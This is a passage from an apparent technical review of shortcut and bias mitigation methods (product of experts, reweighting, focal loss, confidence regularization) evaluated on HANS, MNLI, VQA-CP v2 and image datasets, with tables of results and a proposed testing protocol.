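1. A large language model proposes surface patterns from 5,000 MNLI training examples without seeing the labels. It writes each pattern as a short program that returns true or false for any sentence pair.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. Of 625 proposals, ten remain after the removal of duplicates and a final ranking.
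3. A language model edits examples to remove a pattern while keeping the correct label, and a second language model checks the label.
4. If the edit clearly lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label, the pattern counts as a shortcut that the classifier uses.

Nine patterns passed the last step for BERT and six for RoBERTa. They cover word overlap, negation and hypotheses much longer than their premise. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues had avoided using a single classifier for all biases because it might learn relations between the biased features. But learning those relations also prevents the double counting described above.

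Training BERT with a product of experts raised its accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 63.8%. Its accuracy on neutral MNLI pairs with a negation, the group it handled worst, rose from 62.1% to 71.3%, but there are only 87 such pairs, so it classified just eight more correctly. Overall accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.6% to 83.7%. One training procedure reduced errors from two known biases, though unevenly. On non-entailed HANS pairs, accuracy was 54.3% when the hypothesis rearranged the premise's words, but only 15.3% when it repeated an unbroken stretch of them.

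Ravuru and Srivastava also measured how much the edits still changed the debiased models' predictions. The product of experts reduced this effect by 52% on average, with a standard deviation of 23 points across runs. Retraining the whole model on data with equal numbers of each combination of label and pattern reduced it by 62%, but gained only 4.4 points on HANS. The larger reduction in measured reliance on the patterns did not bring a larger gain on HANS.

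### Ordinary data from other sources

A method can reduce a model's reliance on word overlap yet barely change its accuracy on ordinary data, where pairs like those in HANS are rare. If they make up under 1% of a new dataset, as in MNLI, and debiasing adds 7 points on them, overall accuracy rises by less than 0.1 points. Ordinary data is therefore more useful for detecting harm from this kind of debiasing than for detecting its benefits. Cues in the hypothesis affect many more examples, so reducing reliance on them could change accuracy more.

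The table shows the average change from ordinary training in four studies, all with BERT as the main model. The first two tested on versions of the same four datasets: RTE, SICK, SciTail and the GLUE diagnostic set.

| Study | Training data | Debiasing | Test data | Average change | Strength tuned for each test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | MNLI | Word overlap, product of experts | Four datasets | −1.4 | No |
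| Liu and colleagues | MNLI | Hypothesis, product of experts | Four datasets | −1.3 | No |
| Utama and colleagues | MNLI | Word overlap, confidence regularization | Four datasets | +0.4 | No |
| Utama and colleagues | MNLI | Unknown bias, confidence regularization | Four datasets | +1.1 | No |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | SNLI | Hypothesis, product of experts | Twelve datasets | +0.8 | Yes |
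| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | SNLI | Hypothesis, focal loss | Twelve datasets | +1.0 | Yes |
| Ravuru and Srivastava | MNLI | Nine patterns, product of experts | SNLI | +0.2 | No |

All six of Liu and colleagues' single-bias models scored below the ordinary model on the general average. But all six were compared with the same ordinary model, so an unusually high score from that model would produce the same pattern. The average also combines different measures: a correlation coefficient for the diagnostic set and accuracy for the other three sets.

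Utama and colleagues reused the models from their main experiments without adjusting them to the new data. They compared a model debiased against word overlap with two self-debiased models, which used the small-subset BERT as their bias-only model. The table shows accuracy.

| Test set | Ordinary | Word overlap | Self-debiased | Self-debiased, with annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICK | 55.2 | 56.4 | 58.2 | 57.3 |
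| RTE | 63.6 | 63.1 | 64.1 | 64.2 |
| GLUE diagnostic | 58.6 | 58.0 | 59.0 | 59.1 |
| SciTail | 65.4 | 66.8 | 65.8 | 66.4 |

Utama and colleagues conclude that addressing several biases at once generalizes better than targeting one. They cite a similar finding by Wu and colleagues (2020) in reading comprehension, where models debiased against a single bias did significantly worse on other datasets. Their own results support this conclusion only weakly, since the average gain of the self-debiased model drops from 1.1 to 0.4 points without SICK. They ran this test only for confidence regularization, which changes MNLI accuracy less than reweighting or a product of experts does, so the result may not apply to those methods.

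Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tested transfer most widely. They trained BERT on SNLI, debiased it against hypothesis cues and tested it on twelve datasets, mapping SNLI's three labels to each dataset's own labels. For Quora Question Pairs, for example, they treated duplicate questions as entailment.

| Test set | Ordinary | Focal loss | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciTail | 67.64 | +1.7 | +3.8 |
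| SPR | 59.85 | +1.6 | +2.6 |
| FN+ | 53.16 | +1.6 | +0.4 |
| ADD-ONE-RTE | 87.34 | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| Quora Question Pairs | 67.78 | +1.5 | +0.8 |
| DPR | 49.50 | +1.2 | +0.6 |
| JOCI | 50.06 | +1.1 | +0.8 |
| SICK | 57.05 | +0.9 | +0.2 |
| MPE | 69.50 | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| GLUE diagnostic | 54.08 | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 73.98 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| MNLI, matched | 74.40 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

Both methods improved performance on ten datasets but not on the two MNLI sets. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues had expected this exception because MNLI has the same hypothesis biases as SNLI.

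However, for each test set, they tried seven debiasing strengths between 0.4 and 5 and kept the one that did best on labelled development data from the target dataset. Ordinary training has no such setting, so they compared the best of seven debiased models with one ordinary model. This would favour the debiased model even if debiasing had no effect. If accuracy on a target varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of seven runs would score on average about 1.35 points more than a single run. Most of the reported gains are about that size or smaller.

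Liu and colleagues measured how much selection on the target helps a BERT model without debiasing. When they chose the model on each target's own development data instead of MNLI's, accuracy rose by 1.0 points on SICK, 1.2 on SciTail and 2.5 on DNLI, a collection of other language tasks recast as inference. The average rise over seven datasets was 0.8 points, about the same as the average gain that Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues report for debiasing. Selection may not explain all of the gains from debiasing, since it brought no gain on the MNLI sets, and the 3.8 points gained with debiasing on SciTail are more than one would expect from selection.

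The experiment shows only that some strength of debiasing helps on many of the ten datasets, if the user has labelled examples from each dataset to choose that strength. Such a user could also train on those examples. The experiment doesn't show that one debiased model, with its settings fixed in advance, would do better on all ten.

Ravuru and Srivastava compared several methods without adjusting them to each test set. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI and averaged the results over three runs. The group-weighted version of the product of experts also gives more weight to rare combinations of label and pattern. LEACE, an alternative to adversarial training, applies a linear projection to the model's representations to erase the directions that encode the patterns.

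| Method | SNLI, BERT | HANS, BERT | SNLI, RoBERTa | HANS, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.1 | 52.4 | 84.3 | 74.5 |
| Product of experts | 80.2 | 63.8 | 84.7 | 78.0 |
| Product of experts, group-weighted | 80.0 | 65.0 | 84.4 | 78.6 |
| Retraining on balanced groups | 79.6 | 56.8 | 84.2 | 76.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 75.4 | 58.2 | 81.9 | 72.5 |
| LEACE | 62.6 | 57.3 | 82.3 | 71.6 |

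Both versions of the product of experts improved HANS accuracy by more than 11 points with BERT and changed SNLI accuracy by less than the variation between runs. Because SNLI and MNLI have similar hypothesis biases, the SNLI result shows no harm on related data but is little evidence about data with different biases. Just Train Twice improved BERT's accuracy on HANS but lowered its SNLI accuracy by almost 5 points. With RoBERTa, it lowered accuracy on both.

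The debiased models did no better than chance (33%) on ANLI, a dataset of examples that people wrote to fool trained models. With a product of experts, BERT scored between 22.9% and 29.9% on the dataset's three parts, averaging 27.1%, and RoBERTa scored between 27.4% and 31.8%, averaging 29.7%. Liu and colleagues measured almost the same accuracy, 27.7% and 29.4%, for BERT and RoBERTa models with ordinary training on MNLI. The runs and test data may differ in detail, but there is no sign that removing the nine patterns helps against examples designed to be difficult in other ways.

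Ravuru and Srivastava also used the inference models for two other tasks without further training, choosing the answer by the probability of entailment. With the product of experts, accuracy in classifying the sentiment of film reviews rose by 0.8 points for BERT and fell by 1.5 for RoBERTa. Accuracy in classifying news articles by topic fell by 5.8 points for BERT and 1.8 for RoBERTa, but BERT's scores on that task varied by 5 to 8 points between runs.

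Debiasing against the wrong features can also lower accuracy on new data. In a separate experiment on IMDB film reviews, the statistical tests selected words such as "stupid" and "excellent", which express the sentiment the classifier has to recognize. Removing them barely changed BERT's predictions, so none of the words passed the final step. Ravuru and Srivastava then debiased against these words anyway, by retraining on balanced groups. In a single run, accuracy stayed at about 92% on IMDB but changed on other sources. It rose from 87.8% to 89.0% on another set of film reviews, but fell from 91.4% to 90.7% on Yelp reviews and from 79.0% to 75.3% on tweets.

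## How much of a reported gain comes from how the experiment was run?

On VQA-CP v2, how researchers ran the experiment can account for most of a reported gain. On HANS it accounts for less, but in one case tuning one setting on the test set added 2.7 points, and two runs of the same undebiased BERT can differ by as much as debiasing usually adds.

### Three practices on VQA-CP v2

In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney and colleagues describe three practices that make results on VQA-CP v2 look better than they are.

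1. Most methods rely on knowing how the test set was made. Because the test answers roughly invert the training frequencies, a method gains by avoiding common training answers. Some methods even receive the question type as input.
2. The dataset has no official validation set, so many researchers chose their settings on the test set.
3. Nearly all researchers measured in-distribution accuracy on a second copy of the model, which they trained and tested on VQA v2. That dataset pairs each question with two images that have different answers, so "yes" and "no" are about equally common. A method that avoids common answers has little to avoid there and does less damage.

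To find out how much these practices can achieve, Teney and colleagues built three deliberately simple baselines. The first picks a random answer according to the training frequencies for the question's type. The second inverts those frequencies, so if 80% of the training answers are "no" and 20% are "yes", it answers "yes" 80% of the time. The third is an ordinary network that always outputs its second-highest-scoring answer.

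The fourth, a random-image regularizer, is close to published adversarial methods and to the random premises of Belinkov and colleagues. It pairs each question with the image from another question and adds a term to the loss:

L = L_main + λ p(original answer | question, random image).

The network lowers this term by giving the original answer a low probability when the image doesn't support it. Because the original answer is usually common for that question type, a high λ also teaches the network to avoid common answers.

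The table shows accuracy. The first column of results is for 8,000 questions held out from the VQA-CP training data, and the last is for a copy retrained on VQA v2.

| Method | Held-out | Test, all | Yes/no | Number | Other | VQA v2, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 37.62 | 10.44 | 25.87 | 9.27 | 2.57 | 31.98 |
| Random answers, inverted | 24.35 | 31.81 | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 | 27.52 |
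| Ordinary network | 64.73 | 38.82 | 42.98 | 12.18 | 43.95 | 59.93 |
| Top answer masked | 30.90 | 40.61 | 82.44 | 27.63 | 22.26 | 31.84 |
| Random images, λ = 5 | 59.28 | 51.15 | 75.06 | 24.30 | 45.99 | 59.22 |
| Random images, λ = 12 | 54.24 | 55.37 | 83.89 | 41.60 | 44.20 | 57.24 |

The inverted random answers use only the first few words of the question, not the image, but they score higher than every published method in the comparison on yes/no and number questions. Learned-mixin with its entropy penalty, for example, scored 72.58% on yes/no questions and 31.12% on number questions.

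Random guessing fails on the "other" questions because they have too many possible answers. But a simple classifier can tell from the question which kind of answer is needed, with over 99% accuracy. The scores in the table imply that about 29% of the test questions are yes/no, 15% are number and 56% are other. A system that used inverted random answers for yes/no and number questions and the ordinary network for the rest would therefore score about 56%, compared with 52% for learned-mixin with the penalty.

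With λ = 12, the random-image regularizer gains 16.6 points over the ordinary network. Only about 0.1 of these points come from the "other" questions, which make up more than half of the test set. The same model loses 10.5 points on questions held out from its training set. In-distribution accuracy is usually measured by retraining the model on VQA v2 and testing it there, which shows a loss of only 2.7 points and so misses about three quarters of the loss. RUBi's 2-point loss on VQA v2 also comes from a retrained copy, so it probably understates what the model trained on VQA-CP v2 would lose.

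When Teney and colleagues trained and tested only on the "other" questions, the regularizer at its best setting (λ = 4) raised test accuracy from 45.96% to 47.95% and lowered held-out accuracy by 2.25 points. Three published methods gained between 1.4 and 4.7 points in the same comparison. These gains are a better estimate of what the methods achieve than the overall scores, because guessing can't produce them. They are still somewhat inflated, because Teney and colleagues followed the usual practice of reporting the training pass with the best test accuracy.

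### Choosing settings without out-of-distribution data

The second practice is hard to replace. In the table, as λ rises from 0 to 5 to 12, held-out accuracy falls from 64.73% to 59.28% to 54.24%, while test accuracy rises from 38.82% to 51.15% to 55.37%. The shortcut works on held-out training data, so selecting λ on that data would turn debiasing off. Selecting on the test set would pick λ = 12, the strongest setting, which also does the most to avoid common training answers.

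An out-of-distribution validation set would help a researcher choose settings, but it would also reveal how the test data differs from the training data. Someone who deploys a classifier on unknown data won't have that information. Clark and colleagues suggest using validation data with a shift that is related to the test set's but different. None of their datasets included such data, so they chose their settings using the test sets.

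The entropy penalty's contribution to learned-mixin's gains varies widely between datasets. On VQA-CP v2, it contributed 3.4 of the 12.9 points gained. On AddSent, learned-mixin without the penalty did slightly worse than ordinary training, so the whole 9.3-point gain depends on the penalty, whose strength was chosen on the test set. The best strength was 0.03 on HANS, 0.36 on VQA-CP v2 and 2.0 on Adversarial SQuAD, so a user with a new dataset couldn't copy a value from these. The plain product of experts has no penalty strength to tune.

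When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tuned γ on HANS, the gain from debiased focal loss rose from 7.4 to 10.1 points. Just over a quarter of the 10.1-point gain comes from tuning on the test set.

The same dilemma applies to choosing when to stop training. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, tracked accuracy on many test sets while models trained on inference data. Scores on the ordinary MNLI and SNLI sets had rank correlations above 0.95 with each other, but much lower correlations with scores on most challenge sets. HANS accuracy fluctuated strongly while MNLI accuracy followed a smooth curve. A checkpoint chosen for its MNLI score may therefore have an unusually high or low HANS score by chance.

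### Variation between random seeds

Even with all settings fixed, HANS scores vary greatly between runs. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MNLI 100 times without debiasing. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the final classification layer and the order of the training examples. The table shows the runs' accuracy in per cent.

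| Test data | Lowest | Mean | Highest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6 | 84 | 84.8 | Below 0.5 |
| HANS, non-entailed, words rearranged | 5 | 28 | 55 | 12 |
| HANS, non-entailed, unbroken stretch | 1 | 5 | 14 | 2 |
| HANS, non-entailed, complete phrase or clause | 3 | 13 | 24 | 4 |

On pairs that only swap subject and object, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

The pairs with rearranged words make up a sixth of HANS, so a rise in accuracy from 5% to 55% on them alone adds 8.3 points to the overall score, more than most debiasing methods gain. Accuracy on these pairs has a standard deviation of 12 points, which adds about 2 points to the standard deviation of the overall score. That is close to the 1.9 points that Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues measured over four ordinary runs.

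If single runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of 2.8 points. Even if a debiasing method had no effect, comparing two single runs would show a difference of 4 points or more about one time in six. The 7.4-point gain from focal loss is far too large to be explained by variation between runs, because it is a difference between averages of four runs, and the debiased runs differed by only a few tenths of a point.

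The variation is more than noise around a single solution. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* describes follow-up work on the same 100 models.

The 2023 paper reports that the runs that did well on rearranged pairs and the runs that failed lie in separate basins of the loss, so training settles on one of two strategies. An average over a few runs mixes the two, and a method might raise that average just by making the better strategy more likely.

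Zhou and colleagues trained each model ten times and found that how much results varied between runs depended on the test set. Adjusted for test-set size, BERT's standard deviation was 11 times as large on HANS as on MNLI. It was about the same on SNLI hard as on MNLI, and 2.6 times as large on AddSent as on ordinary SQuAD. Single-run results on hard subsets such as SNLI hard are therefore more dependable than those on HANS.

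They trace the instability mainly to correlations between test examples. HANS has 30,000 pairs but only 30 templates. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of getting each pair right in a given run. The standard deviation of the overall score would be 0.3 points if the pairs were independent, but 9 points if all 1,000 pairs from a template were right or wrong together. A significance test that treats the pairs as independent would therefore make chance differences between two runs look significant.

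Baselines for image classifiers also vary between papers. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports a worst-group accuracy of 64.9 ± 1.5% for ordinary training on Waterbirds, while Fazla and Hashemi got 81.2% from ordinary training after balancing the classes. With a 16-point difference between baselines, a gain calculated from another paper's baseline can be badly wrong. The Superclass paper's baseline also drops to 46.4 ± 6.9% on a version of Waterbirds where every training background matches the bird.

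### Different tuning data and several biases

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, compared seven methods on images, using the same network and the same kind of search for settings on each dataset. To vary the data used for selection, they defined a weighted accuracy,

Acc(α) = Σ p_gᵅ Acc_g / Σ p_gᵅ,

where p_g is the share of group *g* in the training data and Acc_g is the accuracy on it. With α = 1, the groups have their training proportions, and with α = 0 they count equally. A negative α favours the rare groups. The invented bird classifier from the discussion of worst-group accuracy scores 97.1% at α = 1, 83.75% at α = 0 and 65.4% at α = −1.

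For CelebA, the researchers trained nine versions of each method and selected one at each of seven values of α between −1 and 2. For RUBi and two methods that use group labels, accuracy on the rarest group, blond men, depended strongly on α. The methods least sensitive to α did not improve on ordinary training. Learning from Failure's accuracy varied on both rare and common groups. With its published setting of 0.7, it reached 86% on blond men but did poorly on everyone else, and the best setting was 0.1.

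They also built Biased MNIST, where the task is to recognize a digit in one cell of a grid. Seven other features, such as the digit's colour, the background colour and the shapes in the other cells, each point to the correct digit in 70% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Their third dataset, GQA-OOD, contains questions about images and has many sources of bias, which are hard to list in full. The table shows accuracy, with all groups weighted equally on the first two datasets and frequent and rare answers weighted equally on the third.

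| Method | Receives bias labels | CelebA | Biased MNIST | GQA-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 80.3 | 42.0 | 44.8 |
| RUBi | Yes | 87.2 | 38.9 | 24.1 |
| Learning Not to Learn (adversarial) | Yes | 79.2 | 40.6 | 28.6 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 88.5 | 27.2 | 26.4 |
| Learning from Failure | No | 77.8 | 56.6 | 45.1 |

RUBi's bias-only model received the bias label directly in these experiments. RUBi helped on CelebA, which has one labelled bias, but hurt on the other two datasets. On Biased MNIST, RUBi and the group methods reduced the classifier's reliance on the labelled feature, but it still relied heavily on the others. Even with all seven features labelled, every method that used the labels still scored below ordinary training.

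On GQA-OOD, RUBi's score depended on how the researchers defined the bias. It was 44.1% when the label only distinguished frequent from rare answers, and 5.6% when it distinguished 115 types of answer. Removing a broadly defined bias can therefore ruin a model's performance on the task, although both scores come from single runs.

Shrestha and colleagues conclude that researchers should focus on methods that don't need bias labels. The results of one such method, Learning from Failure, support this on Biased MNIST, but it did worse than ordinary training on CelebA, where the bias is simpler.

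Later tests with two biases also find that methods handle them unevenly. On a version of MNIST with a different colour on each half of the background, *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* found that most methods relied more on the left colour than on the right. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) compared methods that adjust CLIP, an image-and-text model, without retraining it. It used UrbanCars, a dataset where the background and a nearby object both correlate with the type of car. On the worst combination of these two shortcuts, unmodified CLIP scored 0%, and three debiasing methods scored 0%, 1.6% and 58.1%. These methods don't train a bias-only model, so the result is more relevant to how to test for several biases than to the methods in this report.

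### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Some recent papers rerun older methods under a common protocol, which makes the comparison fairer but doesn't remove the selection problem. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) tuned each method by random search and kept the checkpoint with the best worst-group accuracy, even for methods designed to work without group labels. Those methods' scores therefore show what they can achieve with labels that their intended users lack. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) makes this requirement explicit by listing Just Train Twice among the methods that need group labels for validation.

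When no group labels exist, *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) selects models by their accuracy on the worst class. This needs only class labels, but it can miss a group that the model classifies poorly. The invented bird classifier gets 98.0% of landbirds and 94.6% of waterbirds right, so its worst-class accuracy is 94.6%, even though it gets only 60% of waterbirds on land right. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) also works without group labels and reserves half of the validation data for model selection.

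### A protocol for testing a debiasing method

The following steps address the problems above. They also work as a checklist for published results.

1. Fix the selection rule before looking at any challenge set. It can be the method's default setting, or the strongest debiasing that stays within a chosen loss on held-out training data. With a limit of 6 points, for example, the second rule would choose λ = 5 over λ = 12 in the VQA-CP v2 table. Search the baseline's settings as thoroughly as the method's.
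2. Train the method and the baseline with at least five random seeds each, and report averages, standard deviations and the scores on each kind of test example. If single runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, five runs each reduce the standard deviation of the difference from 2.8 to 1.3 points.
3. Score the same trained models on every test set, including held-out data from the training distribution. Don't retrain them for the in-distribution test.
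4. Include a shift that the method was not built for. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) tests on images where the shortcut is present but uninformative, on images without it, and on images from other sources. Even a model trained without the shortcut did worse when it was present, so a low score on the first kind of image doesn't prove that a model relies on the shortcut.
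5. Add a baseline that inverts the bias. On VQA-CP v2, this can be the inverted random answers. On SNLI hard, it can be a random choice between the two labels that the hypothesis-only classifier did not pick, which gets half the examples right without using the premise. On HANS, an inverted baseline scores only 50%, so compare accuracy on the entailed and non-entailed halves as well.

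## What does a debiased model rely on instead?

A debiased model often replaces the targeted shortcut with another one. A higher score on a challenge set can't rule this out, because the set breaks the link between the label and one cue but usually leaves other cues in place. To find out which cues a model uses, researchers have planted a second shortcut in artificial data and examined models' internal representations.

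### Planting a second shortcut

In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) built six tasks with two labels each. Every dataset contains a task feature that always predicts the correct label, a targeted bias that the bias-only model captures, and a hidden bias that it doesn't.

Three of the tasks use pairs of ten-number sequences. In Sum Numbers, for example, the model must decide whether the first five numbers of one sequence add up to more than the first five of the other. The targeted bias is an extra number in one of the sequences, "1" for one label and "2" for the other. The hidden bias is that the two sequences have the same number in the last position for one label and in the second-to-last position for the other. The other three tasks use English sentences and test synonyms and antonyms, the logic of "and" and "or", and common sense. A typical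 common-sense question is who "he" refers to in "The sniper shot the terrorist because he had orders".

Ravichander and colleagues measured reliance on a cue by counting how often the model's prediction matches the label the cue suggests. For this measurement, the cues are independent of each other and of the task feature, so a model that doesn't use a cue matches its label about 50% of the time. The main model is BERT, and the results are averages over five runs.

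With ordinary training, agreement with the targeted bias was 85% to 99%. Reweighting and the product of experts lowered it to 47% to 50% on every task. The table shows, in per cent, agreement with the hidden bias and accuracy on test data without either bias. RW stands for reweighting, PoE for product of experts and CR for confidence regularization.

| Task | Hidden bias, ordinary | RW | PoE | CR | Accuracy, ordinary | RW | PoE | CR |
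|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater first number | 53.4 | 59.0 | 60.3 | 58.7 | 94.5 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 85.5 |
| Sum Numbers | 60.6 | 90.4 | 62.7 | 56.3 | 83.0 | 80.1 | 80.8 | 76.8 |
| Factorization | 68.7 | 99.5 | 99.2 | 76.0 | 49.9 | 49.9 | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 75.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 82.5 | 67.6 | 67.1 | 70.1 | 66.6 |
| Logic | 63.7 | 90.4 | 74.6 | 62.7 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 93.8 | 99.1 |
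| Commonsense | 72.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 65.2 | 50.2 | 51.1 | 50.6 | 49.8 |

On Sum Numbers, reweighting lowered agreement with the targeted bias from 97.8% to 49.9% but raised agreement with the hidden bias from 60.6% to 90.4%. Accuracy without either bias fell from 83.0% to 80.1%. In the table, only the product of experts on synonyms and antonyms raised accuracy by more than a point.

Ravichander and colleagues conclude that debiasing consistently increases reliance on the hidden bias. Reliance increased on all six tasks with reweighting and the product of experts, but on only three with confidence regularization. Confidence regularization trains the main model to make less confident predictions on biased examples, so the model benefits less from adopting a new shortcut. It also left more of the targeted bias in place on some tasks (68% agreement on commonsense) and lowered accuracy by 9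 points on the easiest task.

A small calculation shows why reweighting leads a model to switch from the targeted cue to a hidden one. Suppose each cue is right in 90% of training examples, independently of the other, and the bias-only model gives the targeted cue's label a probability of 0.9. The 90% of examples where the targeted cue is right each get a weight of 0.1, and the other 10% each get a weight of 0.9. Both groups then have a total weight of 0.09, so the targeted cue no longer predicts the label. The hidden cue is still right in 90% of each group, so following it is now the easiest way to lower the loss.

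The evidence of switching is less clear on real datasets, because the losses Liu and colleagues measured on untargeted challenge sets were mostly small and could have other causes.

### Tasks the model has not learned

BERT does no better than guessing on factorization and commonsense, with or without debiasing. Ravichander and colleagues therefore removed the hidden bias as well, leaving the targeted bias as the only planted shortcut. Accuracy on commonsense was still between 50.0% and 52.8% with debiasing and 50.3% without it, and accuracy on factorization stayed at 50%.

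Debiasing clearly helped on only one task, comparing the first numbers of two sequences. Reweighting raised accuracy on that task from 86.7% to 95.5%, and the product of experts raised it to 95.2%. On another task, Sum Numbers, the product of experts lowered accuracy from 85.3% to 69.8%.

The researchers also measured how hard each task is to learn. They calculated how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the inputs and a model that improves as labels arrive. Without any learning, a two-way label takes about one bit. Factorization took 16,426 bits for 16,417 test examples, or about one bit each, while comparing first numbers took 3,877 bits for a test set of nearly the same size. The sentence tasks had only 476 examples each and took about one bit per label, even for logic, which BERT solves almost perfectly, so the measure is uninformative for those tasks.

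Ravichander and colleagues argue that debiasing alone is not enough for complex tasks. Their experiments support this for small datasets; the commonsense task has only 2,080 training examples, and more data might have made it learnable. But a bias-only model can only make a shortcut less useful in training, which doesn't help if the network can't learn the alternative from the data it has.

### Evidence that reliance on the target falls

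The drop in agreement with the targeted bias in these experiments is direct evidence that debiasing works as designed. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues looked for the same effect on real data. They calculated the losses of the main model and a bias-only model on each example, then correlated the two across the dataset. A main model that depends on the shortcut should have a low loss where the shortcut works and a high loss where it fails, so the correlation should be high.

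The product of experts and debiased focal loss both had a lower correlation than ordinary training. Of the two, the product of experts had the lower correlation and the higher challenge score on MNLI, while focal loss had both on HANS. These results agree with Ravuru and Srivastava's finding that editing a known pattern out of an example changed a debiased model's predictions less.

However, a lower correlation can have several explanations. A model that has switched to an unrelated shortcut makes its errors on different examples, so its losses also correlate less with the bias-only model's. A model that has inverted the bias would have an even lower correlation. The analysis therefore supports the claim that the model relies less on the target bias, but it can't identify what the model relies on instead.

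### Debiased models often encode more of the bias

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found that a model that relies less on word overlap usually contains more information about it.

They froze each trained BERT and fed its vector for a sentence pair to a probe, a small linear classifier. The overlap probe predicts whether every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. A second probe predicts whether the hypothesis repeats a stretch of the premise, and a third whether it contains one of 27 negative words. In each probing dataset, half the pairs have the property that the probe predicts.

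Probe accuracy alone doesn't show how easily the probe finds the information, so Mendelson and Belinkov also used the bit-counting measure described above. The probe trains on a first portion of the data and predicts the labels in the next. It then retrains on all the data so far and predicts the following portion, and so on. The number of bits for each label is −log₂ of the probability the probe gave it, so a confident correct prediction adds almost nothing to the total. Compression is the number of bits needed without a probe divided by the number needed with one. High compression means the probe learns the property accurately from few examples. For 18,542 pairs, a compression of 3.2 corresponds to about 5,800 bits and 4.9 to about 3,800.

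The table shows results for BERT models trained on MNLI, averaged over five runs. The HANS columns show accuracy on non-entailed pairs.

| Training | Overlap, compression | Overlap, probe accuracy | HANS, words rearranged | Stretch, compression | HANS, unbroken stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 1.4 | 59.7 | – | 1.4 | – |
| Pretraining only | 1.9 | 77.4 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary | 3.2 | 88.8 | 38.9 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
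| Known bias, PoE | 4.0 | 91.7 | 65.3 | 4.2 | 17.4 |
| Known bias, focal loss | 4.0 | 92.6 | 67.4 | 4.4 | 28.4 |
| Small subset, CR | 4.6 | 92.3 | 53.2 | 4.3 | 18.4 |
| Small network, PoE | 3.6 | 90.9 | 63.5 | 3.9 | 13.2 |
| Small network, focal loss, end to end | 4.9 | 93.0 | 74.0 | 4.7 | 57.6 |

All eight debiased models that Mendelson and Belinkov trained on MNLI did better than ordinary BERT on these HANS pairs and had higher compression. Compression also rose steadily as the strength of focal loss increased from γ = 1 to γ = 4, which is good evidence that debiasing itself causes the increase.

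The evidence that more robust models encode more bias is weaker. Among the eight MNLI models, the correlation between the HANS gain and compression was 0.36 for overlap and 0.63 for unbroken stretches. Across all datasets and biases, six of seven such correlations were positive, but with only six to eight models each, none was statistically significant at the 5% level. On SNLI, two debiased models did better than ordinary BERT on HANS despite lower compression (4.2 and 4.1, compared with 4.6).

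Mendelson and Belinkov probed the MNLI models for nine linguistic properties, such as tense and whether the subject is singular or plural. Most differences between the debiased and ordinary models were no larger than the variation between runs, so debiasing did not make all information easier to extract.

### Why a robust model might encode the bias

A probe measures what information a model's vectors contain, but the model doesn't necessarily use that information to make predictions. Ravichander and colleagues give this as their reason for studying predictions instead. Mendelson and Belinkov themselves write that extractable bias is "not necessarily a bad trait".

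A robust model might also need information about the bias to recognize when the bias could mislead it. For example, given "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", a model that detects the complete word overlap can give more weight to word order.

The training objective can directly reward the main model for detecting the shortcut. Confidence regularization, for example, sets less confident targets for examples where the shortcut is strong, so the main model must identify those examples to reproduce the targets. This may be why it had one of the highest compression values in the table despite a modest gain on HANS. A product of experts has a similar effect when the bias-only model's probabilities are wrong, because the main model must recognize the shortcut to correct them.

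Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, confirmed the rise in compression but also showed that a model can become more robust without it. Their method, debiasing contrastive learning (DCT), adds a term to the ordinary loss that acts on the main model's vectors:

1. A TinyBERT serves as the bias-only model. Training examples that it gets wrong with a confidence of at least 0.6 form a set in which the shortcut misleads.
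2. For each training example, the method picks examples from this set that have the same label but are as dissimilar as possible, and pulls their vectors towards the example's.
3. It also finds an example with a different label that the bias-only model represents almost identically, and pushes its vector away.

Two pairs that share only a shortcut therefore move apart, while two pairs that share only a label move together.

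| Training | Overlap, compression | Negative words, compression | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.29 | 2.44 | 84.16 | 61.22 |
| Reweighting | 3.68 | 2.53 | 82.56 | 66.18 |
| Product of experts | 3.68 | 2.47 | 81.62 | 67.27 |
| Confidence regularization | 4.34 | 2.70 | 84.15 | 64.89 |
| DCT | 2.79 | 1.88 | 84.19 | 68.30 |

DCT has the lowest compression and the highest HANS score, with no drop on MNLI. Its advantage over the product of experts on HANS is only one point, about the size of the standard deviations. With examples chosen only by label, the same contrastive loss scored 63.24% on HANS, so most of the gain comes from how the method selects examples. *BLIND* (2022), which studies demographic bias, also found less extractable information after debiasing.

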